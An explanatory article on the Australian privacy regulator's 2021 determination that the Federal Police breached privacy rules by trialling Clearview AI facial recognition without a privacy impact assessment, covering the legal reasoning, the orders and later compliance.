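# The Australian privacy regulator's 2021 determination on the Federal Police's use of Clearview AI

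## The Clearview AI trial and how it came to light

On 26 November 2021 Australia's Information Commissioner, Angelene Falk, found that the Australian Federal Police (AFP) had interfered with the privacy of people whose photographs its members uploaded to Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition tool. The members, who belonged to a centre that investigates child sexual exploitation, had tried the tool without first assessing the risks to the people in the photographs. Falk based her finding on that missing assessment and the weak internal systems behind it, and did not rule that police may never use facial recognition.

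### The regulator, the police and the rules

Falk headed the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national regulator for privacy and freedom of information, and was also Privacy Commissioner at the time. The OAIC oversees every federal agency and most of the private sector, including all businesses with a turnover above $3 million a year, according to the briefing notes in the OAIC's *Privacy Folder*. It can open an investigation without receiving a complaint. An investigation may end in a determination, a formal decision under section 52 of the Privacy Act 1988 in which the Commissioner can declare a breach and order steps to prevent a repeat.

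The AFP is Australia's national police force and also polices the Australian Capital Territory. It leads the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation (ACCCE), whose members took part in the trial. Part of the centre's work is to identify offenders and victims, which makes a tool that searches by face appealing.

The AFP had to comply with the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), the binding rules in Schedule 1 to the Privacy Act on how federal agencies and larger businesses handle personal information. The Australian Federal Police (2024) also hold their contractors and consultants to these rules. APP 1.2, the principle at issue in the case, requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to set up practices, procedures and systems that ensure it complies with the rules. Federal agencies must also follow the Australian Government Agencies Privacy Code of 2017 (the Code). Clause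 12 of the Code requires them to do a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for every project with a high privacy risk. A PIA is a written study of how a project will affect people's privacy and how to avoid or reduce any harm. A shorter preliminary check, the threshold assessment, shows whether a project is risky enough to need one. The Act uses "interference with privacy", more broadly than in everyday speech, to mean a breach of an APP or a binding code in relation to someone's personal information.

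### How Clearview's tool works

Clearview AI is a New York company co-founded by Hoan Ton-That, an Australian. Its software automatically copies, or scrapes, photographs from social media platforms and other public websites. At the time of the case, its database held at least three billion photographs. The company uses the faces in them to produce biometric templates, which are sets of measurements that a computer can compare.

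In *Clearview AI facial recognition case highlights need for clarity on law*, Richardson, Goldenfein and Andrejevic (2022) describe how a search works. The user uploads a "probe image" of any person, and the software compares the template of that face with the templates in the database. It then retrieves other photographs that it classifies as the same person. Each result links to the place where the photograph appeared, according to the OAIC's (2021) announcement of its finding against the AFP. The tool doesn't need to supply a name, because a link to someone's Instagram account is often enough to identify them.

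A police mugshot collection covers people the police have already dealt with, whereas Clearview's database includes anyone whose face is on the open web. Falk observed in OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians’ privacy* that only a fraction of those people would ever be connected to a police investigation. Uploading a photograph raises a second privacy problem, because the officer passes it to a private company overseas, and the face may be that of an abused child or of someone merely under suspicion. The OAIC found that the AFP had not assessed the risks of doing this, or Clearview's security practices, accuracy or safeguards. Critics had attacked the company's own accuracy testing, which Ton-That defended as diligent and thorough, according to Swinburne University's *Australian police are using the Clearview AI facial recognition system* (2020).

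### The trial, November 2019 to January 2020

Clearview provided free trials to ACCCE members between 2 November 2019 and 22 January 2020. The members had learned that other law enforcement agencies had used the tool to identify several people, according to the law firm Davies Collison Cave's *Telecommunications, Media And Technology (TMT) Law Update* (2022). Justin Warren, an IT consultant who later obtained the AFP's emails, argued in *Emails from Clearview.AI*, his published correspondence with the force, that the context of the redacted passages pointed to an invitation from someone in an Australian state agency.

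The news site Crikey reported from the same documents that Ton-That, in his welcome emails, told new users to "search a lot" and to refer their colleagues. One officer called the app "Bit creepy but very cool" when recommending it to another.

Falk counted ten ACCCE members who registered for accounts, more than earlier figures had shown. In April 2020 the AFP said that Clearview had sent nine invitations and that seven officers had activated the trial and run searches, according to iTnews' *AFP admits to trialling controversial facial recognition tool Clearview AI*. Crikey reported nine registrations and a trial start date of 2 December, a month later than the date that both the AFP and the OAIC give. Falk's figure is preferable because it came last, after a formal investigation, but it includes everyone who registered, whether or not they ran searches.

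The number of photographs they uploaded is much harder to establish. *Documents reveal AFP's use of controversial facial recognition technology Clearview AI* (2020), a report by the national broadcaster ABC that The New Daily republished, drew on the released documents. It described searches for five "persons of interest" and a test in which an officer used pictures of herself and a colleague, which makes at least seven faces. Crikey reported that internal emails put the number of searches at more than 100. The press had already published the same figure from leaked records, so the emails may only repeat it, and one photograph can be used for several searches. The AFP told the OAIC that it did not know the number because it no longer had access to the platform.

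The AFP did not know because it had kept almost no records of its own. *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the passages of the determination that contain Falk's findings on this point. The dates when participants registered are unknown. The AFP had no logs of who had opened or used the tool, and for many uploads it could not tell which image an officer had sent. Reconstructing the trial would have meant relying on Clearview, or on the memories and stray emails of the people involved.

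The participants searched for victims, people of interest to investigators, one alleged offender, ordinary members of the public and the AFP's own staff, Davies Collison Cave reported. Falk recorded that the victims included children and other vulnerable people. Some of the pictures they uploaded were publicly available, and others derived from images that had circulated on underground marketplaces, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*. An officer who uploads her own portrait risks mostly her own privacy, but a victim has no say in whether an officer sends their picture to Clearview.

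The evidence on whether the tool helped is thin and not entirely consistent. In December 2019 an officer wrote to a colleague that a suspect's mugshot had produced a hit on the man's Instagram account. Yet an executive briefing note, reported by The New Daily, stated that no Australian personal information had been "successfully retrieved" through the platform. Both can be true if the suspect was not Australian, and Crikey reported searches for people both inside and outside the country. According to the briefing note, officers had used Clearview operationally only once, to try to locate a suspected victim of imminent sexual assault. That is hard to reconcile with the mugshot search, unless running a suspect's face through the system "out of interest", as the officer put it, does not count as operational use.

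Some participants knew that nobody had cleared the software. When one officer asked in December whether the information security staff had raised any concerns, another replied that they "haven't even gone down that path yet" and were running the app on a personal phone. iTnews accurately described the episode as "shadow IT", meaning software that staff adopt without the knowledge of the people responsible for approving it. The AFP had no contract and had paid nothing, so nobody had to consider privacy as part of a purchasing process.

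### Denials, refusals and an admission

Clearview AI came to public attention on 18 January 2020, when the New York Times published an exposé titled "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It". Australian journalists began asking local police forces whether they were customers. In a media article of 21 January, an AFP spokesperson said the force did not use the tool.

This was wrong, and people inside the ACCCE knew it. "Maybe someone should tell the media that we are using it!" an officer wrote that day. The centre's coordinator of operations, who seems to have learned of the trial from the news, emailed staff to ask who had approved the software and what they had done to check that information would be secure. The coordinator added that staff should not use any software without the appropriate clearance. On 22 January officers were directed to stop using Clearview, and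 the trial ended.

Three weeks later, on 13 February, the AFP refused three requests for documents under the Freedom of Information Act, saying it had identified no information relating to Clearview. BuzzFeed News, drawing on leaked records, then named the AFP as one of about 2,200 law enforcement agencies worldwide that had used the platform. The AFP again denied using it.

The AFP admitted the trial in April 2020, in written answers to questions arising from a parliamentary review of Australia's data retention laws. It said the ACCCE had run a "limited pilot" to find out whether the tool suited child exploitation investigations, but that the AFP had signed no procurement arrangement and had not adopted Clearview across the whole force. InnovationAus' *AFP admits using ‘problematic’ face app* quoted the AFP's explanation for its earlier denials, which was that outside the ACCCE's operational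 command "there was no visibility that this trial had commenced".

This is a believable account of the spokesperson's denial in January, since a press officer asking around headquarters would not learn about an app on somebody's personal phone. It accounts less well for the refusals in February. By then the ACCCE's coordinator had demanded an explanation in writing, officers had been under instructions to stop for three weeks, and relevant emails existed. Perhaps the staff who handled the requests never asked the ACCCE, or asked too narrowly. Falk did not accuse anyone of lying. She cited the denial, the refusals and the missing logs when considering whether the AFP had systems to identify and track its own use of new investigative technology, and concluded that it did not.

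The opposition Labor Party drew harsher conclusions. In a statement of 15 April, *Australian Federal Police Use Of Clearview*, Keneally, Dreyfus and Watts (2020) demanded that the Home Affairs Minister, Peter Dutton, say what he had known, and asked whether using a service that hackers had recently breached had endangered child exploitation investigations. They also questioned how the AFP handled information requests, given the three it had turned away.

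A later request had more success. On 28 February 2020, Warren cited BuzzFeed's reporting and asked for every email that Clearview had sent to AFP addresses. The AFP sought more time, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and partly to consult a company with a commercial interest in the documents. It released them on 13 July. Most of what the public knows about how the trial ran day to day comes from documents that the AFP released that month. Crikey counted 109 documents released out of 113, with 35 of them partly blacked out because they contained information from foreign governments, and suggested that the AFP may have run searches for foreign police. This is possible, but the redactions are weak evidence for it, because the AFP had also first heard about the tool from foreign agencies, and emails about that would need redacting too.

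### The OAIC's investigations

The OAIC investigated both Clearview and its police users. It began inquiries into the company in January 2020 and opened a formal investigation in March, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians*. By mid-April it had served the AFP with a notice under section 44 of the Privacy Act, compelling it to produce documents. In July the OAIC and the UK Information Commissioner's Office began gathering evidence about Clearview together. Each regulator examined its own country's police separately, as the OAIC (2021) explained when the joint work ended.

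Falk ruled on the company first, in a determination dated 14 October 2021 that the OAIC published on 3 November. She found that Clearview had collected Australians' sensitive information without their consent and by unfair means. She also found that it had failed to take reasonable steps to notify people of the collection, to ensure that the information it disclosed was accurate, and to set up systems for complying with the APPs. Clearview had argued that it did not handle personal information and that the Act did not apply to it because it was an American company. Falk rejected both arguments and ordered it to stop collecting facial images and templates from people in Australia and to destroy those it already had.

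That determination covered how Clearview built and ran its database, but did not decide whether a police force had broken the law by searching it. iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds* reported that Victoria Police, Queensland Police and South Australia Police had also taken up free trials. Much as had happened at the AFP, Victoria Police denied using the tool, and documents requested by Warren then showed that at least five officers had signed up, according to iTnews' *Victoria Police admits officers trialled Clearview AI facial recognition tool*. Of the four forces, however, only the AFP is a federal agency and so falls under the OAIC's authority.

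Falk made her determination about the AFP six weeks after the one about Clearview, and the OAIC announced it on 16 December 2021. By then nobody disputed that the trial had taken place or that the AFP had not done a privacy impact assessment. The AFP still did not accept that any of this was an interference with privacy, and Falk gave that as one of her reasons for issuing a formal decision.

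## How the Commissioner reached the finding

Falk first decided that the trial was a high privacy risk project, which meant the AFP had breached clause 12 of the Code by running it without a PIA. She then looked at why nobody had done one, and found that the AFP's policies, record-keeping and training fell short of what APP 1.2 requires.

### Why a small, free trial needed an assessment

Timothy Pilgrim, Falk's predecessor, made the Code in October 2017. It came into force on 1 July 2018, sixteen months before the trial began. Clause 12 of the OAIC's *Australian Government Agencies Privacy Code* (2017) begins: "An agency must conduct a PIA for all high privacy risk projects." Under the clause's second part, a project may be high risk if the agency "reasonably considers" that it will handle personal information in a new or different way, and that this is "likely to have a significant impact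 on the privacy of individuals". Handling means dealing with the information in any way, including disclosing it to someone else.

The Australian Information Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement Privacy (Australian Government Agencies — Governance) APP Code 2017* (2017) treats clause 12 as requiring agencies to consider whether a project is high risk. On this reading, an agency cannot avoid an assessment by never thinking about the risk, though the words "reasonably considers" could seem to allow that. Falk similarly wrote, in the passages that barnoldlaw reproduces, that each agency must be able to demonstrate whether a new way of handling personal information was a high privacy risk project.

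The AFP gave the OAIC no evidence that a project manager or participant had done a threshold assessment, according to Hi-Network's *OAIC determines AFP interfered with privacy of Australians after using Clearview AI* (2021). The Code doesn't mention threshold assessments, so skipping one is not a breach in itself, but the lack of one suggested that nobody had asked whether clause 12 applied.

Clause 12 has no exemption for projects that are small, short or free. The OAIC's *When do agencies need to conduct a privacy impact assessment* (2020) defines "project" broadly, to include new IT systems, artificial intelligence and changes to everyday activities. It advises agencies that a PIA is likely to be necessary if they answer "yes" to any of the risk factors in its template. One factor is the amount of personal information, but most of the others concern the type of information, the people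 it describes and what the agency does with it, so ten officers with a free app can meet several of them with a single upload. The OAIC published this guidance almost eight months after the trial ended, so it is not evidence of what ACCCE members knew at the time. But clause 12 was already in force, and whether it requires a PIA also depends on the effect on individuals.

Falk was satisfied that the uploaded images were personal information, as Davies Collison Cave noted. The legal definition covers information about anyone who is reasonably identifiable, so a photograph can qualify without a name. She also thought it likely that the trial had involved sensitive biometric information. When the OAIC announced her finding against Clearview, she had pointed out that nobody can cancel or reissue this kind of information, as a bank can with a stolen card number. Some of the faces belonged to victims,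 including children, which raised the risk further.

Clearview was overseas and had no Commonwealth contract, which a federal agency can use to bind an outside provider to protect privacy. Without one, the AFP had negotiated no limits on what Clearview might do with a victim's photograph after an officer uploaded it. The AFP also had not examined Clearview's security or accuracy. Falk said in the OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021) that there were "a number of red flags" about the service, which should have prompted a careful assessment.

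Accuracy is especially important when police act on a result, because a false match in a child abuse case could send investigators after an innocent person or away from the child they are trying to find. Falk cited the seriousness of decisions that might follow a search, and said the ACCCE had handled information "in a way that could have serious consequences for individuals".

### The "limited trial" defence

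The AFP told the OAIC that the officers involved had weighed the privacy impacts "through other risk assessment mechanisms" and had judged the risks manageable in a "limited trial", iTnews reported. In their view, the need to share intelligence, identify offenders and remove children from harm in good time outweighed those risks.

This is a serious argument. The trial lasted less than twelve weeks, involved ten accounts and did not commit the AFP to buying anything. The participants had heard that other agencies had identified people with the tool. When an investigator has a photograph of a child who may be suffering abuse that day, any delay could prolong the abuse. A police force also has to try some tools before it knows whether they are worth a full assessment. Clause 12 partly supports the AFP too, because it refers to what the agency reasonably considers, and officers who investigate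 these crimes are well placed to judge how much is at stake. Even the OAIC's guidance accepts that an agency may have already considered privacy risks through some "other risk-assessment process".

Falk rejected the defence and held that the AFP should have done a PIA. The guidance's passage about other processes gives the AFP limited support, because it deals with projects that are not new and whose privacy controls already work well. Clearview was new to the ACCCE, and the AFP's policies had no controls for free trials. A PIA must also be in writing and recommend ways to deal with the risks. Informal weighing by the participants would not meet that standard and would leave the decision to the people keenest to use the tool. The AFP's claim to have weighed the risks is also hard to reconcile with the officer's admission, a month into the trial, that checks with the information security staff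 had not begun.

Only ten officers had accounts, which limited how many people the trial exposed but did not lower the risk to each of them, including any child in an uploaded picture.

Urgency better justifies skipping a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for a particular search than for the whole trial. Clause 12 applies to projects, so the AFP needed one PIA before the trial began, not a new one for every child. Some uploads were not urgent, such as those officers made to test the tool on their own faces. The OAIC advises agencies to match the effort to the level of risk, so a PIA can be short, although a tool with this many risks would have needed more than a page.

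The defence would have been harder to answer if an emergency had arisen before the AFP could finish an assessment. The search for a suspected victim of imminent sexual assault, described in the AFP's briefing note as its only operational use of the tool, came closest to this. Clause 12 makes no exception for emergencies, so an agency that wants to use a new tool in an emergency must assess it beforehand. This is demanding for a unit that cannot predict what its next case will need, though less so if the agency keeps track of the tools its staff are considering, which the AFP did not do.

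Falk accepted part of the AFP's case. She recognised that facial recognition and similar technologies might benefit the public if they had appropriate safeguards, but she objected that the AFP had not worked out what those safeguards should be before it began uploading photographs.

### The failings under APP 1.2

APP 1.2 is about an agency's systems, which may be good even if an employee ignores them. Under clause 8 of the Code, following the Code is part of complying with APP 1.2, but an agency may also have to do more. Falk therefore examined what the AFP had in place before the trial (paragraphs 95 to 109 of the determination).

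Falk gave the AFP some credit for its written policies, which made each functional area (the part of the force running a project) responsible for any privacy impact assessment (PIA) the project needed. The policies also told staff they could ask the Privacy Officer for help deciding whether to do a PIA, and included the officer's contact details. But none of the ten members who registered with Clearview AI did even a threshold assessment, so Falk asked how the AFP had put these policies into practice.

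The AFP had no central means of identifying and recording new investigative technology. Falk thought a more centralised approach would have helped it notice high-risk projects, assess them consistently, and later explain any decision that a project did not need a privacy impact assessment. Instead, the team that wanted a tool decided whether to seek an assessment, and the rest of the force was unlikely to notice if that team did nothing.

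The AFP's policies also failed to cover free trials and free online search tools. Falk thought they should have explained how to assess the risks of these tools and what approval staff needed to use them. She considered the risks foreseeable because search tools are easy to find on the internet and the ACCCE was committed to exploring "new and innovative solutions" as offenders changed their methods.

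The AFP's online training module did not give staff enough information to recognise a high-risk project, or adequately explain how to carry out privacy impact assessments. It didn't make clear who was responsible for doing the assessments and keeping the records, or when staff should consult legal and technical experts. It also left out the risks of uploading AFP-held information to an outside provider without a Commonwealth contract, as the participants later did.

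At least three participants had received no privacy training in the twelve months before the trial. Clause 16 of the Code requires agencies to take reasonable steps to give annual privacy training to all staff with access to personal information, so the AFP may not have met this requirement, although the OAIC did not list a breach of clause 16 among its findings. The content of the training may have mattered more than attendance, since none of the other seven participants did a privacy impact assessment, even if they had all completed the training.

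What counts as a reasonable step under APP 1.2 depends on the circumstances. Falk expected more of the AFP because of the biometric information, the vulnerable victims and the decisions that might follow from a search. She also took into account its role in law enforcement, and the time and cost of better policies and training. barnoldlaw reproduces the four steps that she concluded the AFP should have taken, at a minimum, before the trial:

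1. set up one central system for spotting new investigative technologies that handle personal information, and for keeping accurate records of how staff used them;
2. write policies that identified the privacy risks of these technologies, including free services and trials, and that set out controls and approval processes;
3. give regular and appropriate privacy training to the staff responsible for assessing privacy risk;
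4. do a PIA for the trial.

The fourth step looks circular, because Falk was asking whether the AFP had systems to ensure that it did PIAs, and part of her answer was that it should have done one. She explained that a commitment to doing PIAs is itself one of the practices an organisation should consider under APP 1.2, and that a PIA can show what other practices a new project needs. The criticism of the AFP's systems does not depend on this step. The AFP could have taken the other three steps before anyone at the ACCCE had heard of Clearview, and they might have given the ten members a reason to stop and ask.

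### How a governance failure interferes with someone's privacy

A gap in a police force's training can interfere with the privacy of a particular child under section 13 of the Act, which appears in AustLII's *Privacy Act 1988* (1988). Under that section, the breach of an APP or a code must be "in relation to personal information about the individual".

The photographs were personal information about the people in them, and both the APPs and the Code bound the AFP. Its members uploaded the photographs in a project that lacked the assessment and systems the rules required. The breaches therefore related to information about the people pictured, so under section 13 they were interferences with those people's privacy. The section does not require proof that anyone suffered harm, that Clearview misused a picture or that a search produced a false match.

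The AFP disputed that it had interfered with anyone's privacy. Its position has some intuitive appeal, because a gap in a policy is not about anyone in particular. The Act allows for this to some extent, since the Commissioner can investigate a possible breach of APP 1 on her own initiative, even if an agency's poor systems have not yet affected anybody. But here officers had uploaded real people's photographs. If section 13 did not cover such a case, an agency could ignore the duty to assess a project, handle thousands of people's information in it, and still not legally interfere with anyone's privacy. The Australian Information Commissioner had warned agencies in the 2017 explanatory statement that a breach of the Code would be an interference with privacy.

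Falk's finding at paragraph 110 covers "individuals whose images [the AFP] uploaded". It does not cover people whose photographs were already in Clearview's database, or those whose pictures came back as possible matches. Her earlier determination had dealt with how Clearview treated those people. There is no complete list of the people the finding covers, because the AFP kept no record of many of the images it uploaded.

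### What the finding left undecided

In November 2021, while the investigation was still open, the OAIC said it was examining whether the AFP had complied with the Code. The two breaches it announced the following month both concerned how the AFP assessed and managed risk. The findings did not resolve whether officers could lawfully send photographs to Clearview or use the results.

Whether a search was lawful is a separate question from whether the agency should have done a privacy impact assessment (PIA). The Australian Privacy Principles restrict how an agency collects, uses and discloses personal information, with exceptions that include handling required or authorised by another law. Guidance from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner tells agencies to check for privacy risks even when they have legal authority or plan to rely on an exception. A search could therefore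 be lawful even if the agency breached clause 12 by failing to do a PIA, and a thorough PIA would not make an unlawful search lawful. The finding also leaves open whether a police force may use a database that its supplier built in breach of privacy law. Falk had found only six weeks earlier that Clearview had built its database this way.

Hi-Network reported that the AFP had admitted in April 2020 to running the trial without an appropriate legislative framework. Such an admission would bear on whether the searches were lawful, but Hi-Network does not quote the AFP saying so. Other accounts of the AFP's answers that month describe an admission that it had no procurement arrangement, a separate issue. Hi-Network's claim is too weak to establish that the AFP conceded the searches were illegal.

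A written assessment can still matter in deciding whether a use of facial recognition was lawful. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, later upheld the use of the technology by the hardware chain Bunnings. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology*, evidence of how the company had weighed the privacy risks and considered alternatives was a key part of the decision. The Code does not apply to Bunnings, and using facial recognition in shops is very different from using it to search for abused children. But the AFP would have had little comparable evidence if Falk had asked it to justify the searches themselves.

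It is also uncertain whether a PIA would have stopped the searches. Falk observed that some projects affect privacy so seriously that they should not proceed, but she was speaking generally. The OAIC's guidance stresses that a high-risk project may still go ahead, and that a PIA is meant to identify and reduce the risks. Government bodies have since carried out PIAs of facial recognition tools. The US Department of the Interior's *Clearview AI Adapted PIA* (2026) covers the same product, and the Australian Federal Police's *Privacy Impact Assessment Register* lists a September 2024 assessment of a facial recognition system of its own. These examples show that such assessments are practicable, but not what the outcome would have been for Clearview in 2019.

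Anyone assessing the tool in November 2019 would have had less information than Falk did, because the New York Times had not yet published its exposé and her own findings about the company were two years away. The assessor would have had to ask Clearview where its photographs came from, what it did with uploaded images and how it had tested its accuracy. If the answers were poor, the AFP might have refused the trial, or let officers test the tool only on their own faces until it had a contract. It might have allowed some searches for victims, with a record of each upload, if the answers were good.

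## The remedies and what the police did afterwards

Falk ordered the AFP not to repeat the breaches and to hire an outside reviewer to check whether its systems had improved. The orders had deadlines in 2022, but the public record since then only partly shows whether they worked.

### The orders

Section 52(1A) of the Privacy Act sets out what the Commissioner can declare after an investigation she opened herself. Falk declared that the AFP had interfered with individuals' privacy by running a high privacy risk project without a PIA and by lacking the systems that would have prompted one. She also declared that it must not repeat or continue this conduct. The order therefore did not ban Clearview or facial recognition, and the AFP could comply by assessing the next tool properly.

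The remaining orders were "specified steps", which section 52(1A)(b) lets the Commissioner require within a set period. According to the OAIC's summary, the AFP had to engage an independent assessor to review and report to the regulator on "residual deficiencies" in its practices, procedures, systems and training for privacy assessments. These were any deficiencies that the AFP's own reforms since the trial had not fixed. The AFP then had to make any necessary changes the assessor recommended and ensure that relevant personnel completed an updated privacy training program.

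Hi-Network reported that the assessor's report was due within six months and the training within twelve. Those deadlines fell in late May and late November 2022, counting from the date of the determination. The AFP also had to give the OAIC a timeline for acting on the report, so the changes seem to have had no fixed end date. Hi-Network said the training order covered everyone at the AFP who handles personal information, while the OAIC wrote only of "relevant" personnel, though in a police force the two groups may be almost the same.

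### Why the AFP's own reforms were not enough

The AFP had begun to change before Falk decided the case, and she gave it credit for that. It had updated its privacy management plan for the year from July 2021, with measurable goals. The passages that barnoldlaw reproduces list four other measures the AFP told her about. It had created a position at the ACCCE to evaluate software like Clearview's, and had commissioned a broader review of its privacy governance with help from outside lawyers. It was also reviewing its internal rules so that they would cover free online trials, and its training module to make it more relevant to staff.

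Falk called these "constructive developments" but was not satisfied that they would prevent a repeat, mostly because the AFP had given her too little evidence. It had not explained how any of the measures would fix the failings she had identified. It also gave the OAIC no details of how its policies and approval processes for new technology had changed since January 2020. Falk had sent the AFP a preliminary view that included findings about what training staff should have had, but the AFP did not reply with updated information about its training program.

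Some press accounts misreported the state of the AFP's reforms. iTnews reported that the AFP had tightened its governance of software trials, but in the determination Falk recorded only that a review was under way. Hi-Network overlooked the unfinished reforms when it reported that the AFP had given no indication that it had taken, or would take, steps to prevent similar breaches.

Even with more evidence, the measures might not have been enough. A software evaluator at the ACCCE could stop that team from repeating its mistake, but Falk wanted a coordinated approach across the force. She expected the risk to grow because facial recognition services were becoming more capable and easier to obtain, and other investigators could find them as easily as the ACCCE had.

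### No fine and no compensation

The Commissioner cannot fine anyone through a determination. She has to apply to a court for a civil penalty, which in 2021 could be imposed only for a serious or repeated interference with privacy. The maximum for a company was $2.22 million. Falk would have had to prove her case again in court against an agency that denied interfering with anyone's privacy.

The government already thought the enforcement powers were too weak. A month before the determination, the Attorney-General had released a draft bill to strengthen them, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing* (2021). In December 2022 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for a company to $50 million, three times the benefit it gained from the breach or 30 per cent of its adjusted turnover, whichever is greatest. Penalties based on benefit or turnover suit a business that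 profits from people's data better than a police force, which has no turnover.

Further amendments passed in late 2024 added a lower tier of penalties for interferences with privacy that are not serious, so the OAIC no longer has to prove seriousness before it can ask a court for a penalty. They also let the OAIC issue infringement notices for certain administrative breaches, such as a deficient privacy policy. The amendments could not apply to the police trial, which had ended in January 2020.

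Falk could have awarded compensation, since a determination can include it for loss or damage that an individual has suffered. Her reasons for the specified steps deal only with preventing a repeat. The most likely explanation for the lack of an award is that she had opened the investigation herself, so no complainant was before her with evidence of a loss, and in many cases the AFP could not say whose photographs its members had uploaded. The OAIC's list of its 2025 determinations fits this explanation. Every award of compensation on the list followed an individual's complaint, including one against the federal agency Services Australia. None of the three investigations that the regulator had started itself, including one into facial recognition at Kmart stores, led to an award. The victims and suspects in the ACCCE's uploads were badly placed to complain, because they would rarely learn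 that an officer had searched for their face.

barnoldlaw's post on the determination, published the day the OAIC announced it, described it as issued "somewhat belatedly and with uncertain effect". The first half of that is hard to dispute. Falk made her orders 22 months after the ACCCE had stopped using the tool, and for most of that time nobody outside the AFP was supervising its reforms. The blog also regretted that the OAIC had not used the case to encourage better responses to freedom of information requests. Falk had cited the AFP's three mistaken refusals as evidence of poor record-keeping, and the OAIC regulates freedom of information as well as privacy, yet none of the orders dealt with how the AFP searches for documents.

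Falk addressed the "uncertain effect" with an independent review, which would give the OAIC continuing oversight of the AFP's changes and might reassure the public that someone had checked them. There is a good case for preferring this to a fine. A penalty against a federal agency mostly moves public money from one part of government to another, and it would not have taught an ACCCE officer how to recognise a high-risk project. An assessor can examine approval records and training materials that the AFP had not shown the Commissioner. But the review can reassure the public only if people can find out its results.

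### The public record of compliance

Neither the AFP nor the OAIC appears to have published the assessor's report or a statement on whether the AFP met its deadlines. The order only required the AFP to report to the regulator, so this does not show that it defaulted. The OAIC's briefing notes for a Senate hearing in late 2025 list the breaches and orders in the AFP determination but do not cover whether the AFP complied. They do cover compliance by Property Lovers, a company that the OAIC had ordered to destroy lists of sales leads. The notes record that the company published an apology and supplied a statutory declaration and a consultant's report, but that the OAIC still had doubts and opened a new investigation.

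The ACCCE was in contact with Clearview again in May 2022, just as the assessor's report was falling due, according to emails that the Australian Federal Police released under the Freedom of Information Act. The centre's operations manager and a government affairs assistant at the company exchanged emails with the subject line "FRT Study in Australia" (FRT stands for facial recognition technology). The manager wrote that a meeting had gone well and that "the representatives would love to have the presentation" from someone whose name the AFP blacked out. The presentation was to take place at a meeting in Brisbane on 6 and 7 July. The assistant offered times on both days and proposed a call beforehand, and the manager agreed on 18 May.

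Seven months after the Commissioner found that Clearview had built its database unlawfully, the ACCCE, the unit at the centre of her second determination, was helping the company find an audience. The emails do not show that anyone at the ACCCE used the tool again, or that the presentation went ahead. Nearly all of the 117-page release is redacted, partly to protect foreign relations and information from foreign governments, and it does not reveal who "the representatives" were. Listening to a sales presentation involves no handling of personal information, so it would not require a PIA. Police may also have good reasons to study a technology they cannot yet use.

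Crikey later reported that Clearview was being used indirectly to solve Australian police cases. The AFP had denied that third parties used the technology on its behalf, but confirmed to Crikey that it had given case material to an international law enforcement body. Falk's finding concerned photographs that the AFP's own members uploaded, so it does not directly cover searches by a foreign partner. The person in the photograph faces much the same risk either way, and the AFP still has to justify sending the material abroad as a disclosure under the APPs.

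The order against Clearview itself was less successful. The company applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for a review on 3 November 2021, and Ton-That testified in December 2022 that it was still collecting images from servers in Australia. In May 2023 the Tribunal found that the Privacy Act bound Clearview and that it had breached two of the principles. Ton-That then asserted that the company had stopped all crawling in October 2022 and had excluded Australian servers when it resumed. The Tribunal ordered Clearview to produce documents to support this by 14 August, and on 8 August the company withdrew its application. Falk's original order therefore remained in force, including the duty to delete Australians' images, but it still had to be enforced. In internal papers from June 2024, the OAIC's lawyers estimated that court proceedings would cost $550,000 if Clearview contested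 them and $210,000 if it did not, and that a contested case might take at least one to two years. In a statement from the OAIC (2024) that August, Carly Kind, by then the Privacy Commissioner, announced that further action against the company was not warranted, though the determination still stood. The AFP, by contrast, is an Australian agency that deals with the OAIC regularly, so checking its compliance should have been far easier.

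### Auror

The best public test of the remedy came in 2023 and involved a different tool, a platform run by the New Zealand company Auror. Retailers, including several of Australia's largest chains, use it to record thefts and share the details with each other and with police. Shop staff can upload CCTV footage, descriptions of suspects, social media content and licence plates. Critics object that the platform builds detailed profiles of alleged shoplifters, tracks them from place to place, and may capture information about people with no connection to a crime.

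More than 100 AFP staff had used Auror without a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Crikey exposed this in 2023, according to Information Age (2025), and the AFP suspended its use that July. It resumed using Auror after completing a PIA in December. In an answer to the Greens senator David Shoebridge, the AFP said it had accessed Auror 365 times in 2024.

The use of Auror uncomfortably resembles the Clearview trial. Staff again used an outside company's database of personal information before anyone had assessed it, and a journalist again revealed it. About ten times as many staff were involved this time. The deadline for updated training had passed in November 2022, so the force should have finished the program by mid-2023, and the assessor should have reported a year earlier. Any changes the AFP had made by then had failed to catch its staff's use of Auror.

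The AFP's use of Auror differs from its Clearview trial in ways that favour the force. The licence belongs to ACT Policing, the arm of the force that handles local crime in the capital, which had no part in the Clearview trial. The licence sets conditions on access and use, whereas the AFP had no agreement with Clearview. The AFP also assessed Auror before resuming its use. It told the Senate that it uses the platform only for intelligence, as a way for retailers to pass on information once someone has reported an incident, and that it has agreed to twice-yearly audits of access restrictions. The 365 searches are therefore not evidence of a continuing breach, but they show that police may keep using a tool after assessing it.

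No regulator has ruled on whether the earlier use of Auror breached clause 12. Information Age reported that the OAIC made preliminary inquiries into the AFP but decided in early 2024 to investigate Auror instead. This may have been a sensible use of a small budget, because a finding about Auror would affect every retailer and police force on the platform. But the regulator also passed up a chance to test publicly whether its 2021 orders had worked.

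### What the AFP now assesses

A register that the Australian Federal Police (AFP) publishes under the Code lists the titles and dates of 32 privacy impact assessments. The earliest dates from February 2020, the month after the Clearview trial ended. Twenty-one date from January 2022 or later, after the determination. Clearview is not on the list, so the AFP seems never to have gone back and assessed it.

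Some of the register's entries suggest that investigators had learned the lesson before Falk ruled. In August 2020 the AFP assessed the software for two child protection systems: a victim identification database and a system for sorting reports of abuse. In June 2021 it assessed its cybercrime team's use of HYAS Insight and SpyCloud, commercial products that an investigator might otherwise have tried on a free account. The number of assessments has since fallen, from eight in 2023 to four in 2024 and one in each of 2025 and 2026. That could reflect fewer risky projects, stricter screening at the threshold stage, or projects that nobody has referred. The register does not include the threshold assessments that would help show which explanation is right.

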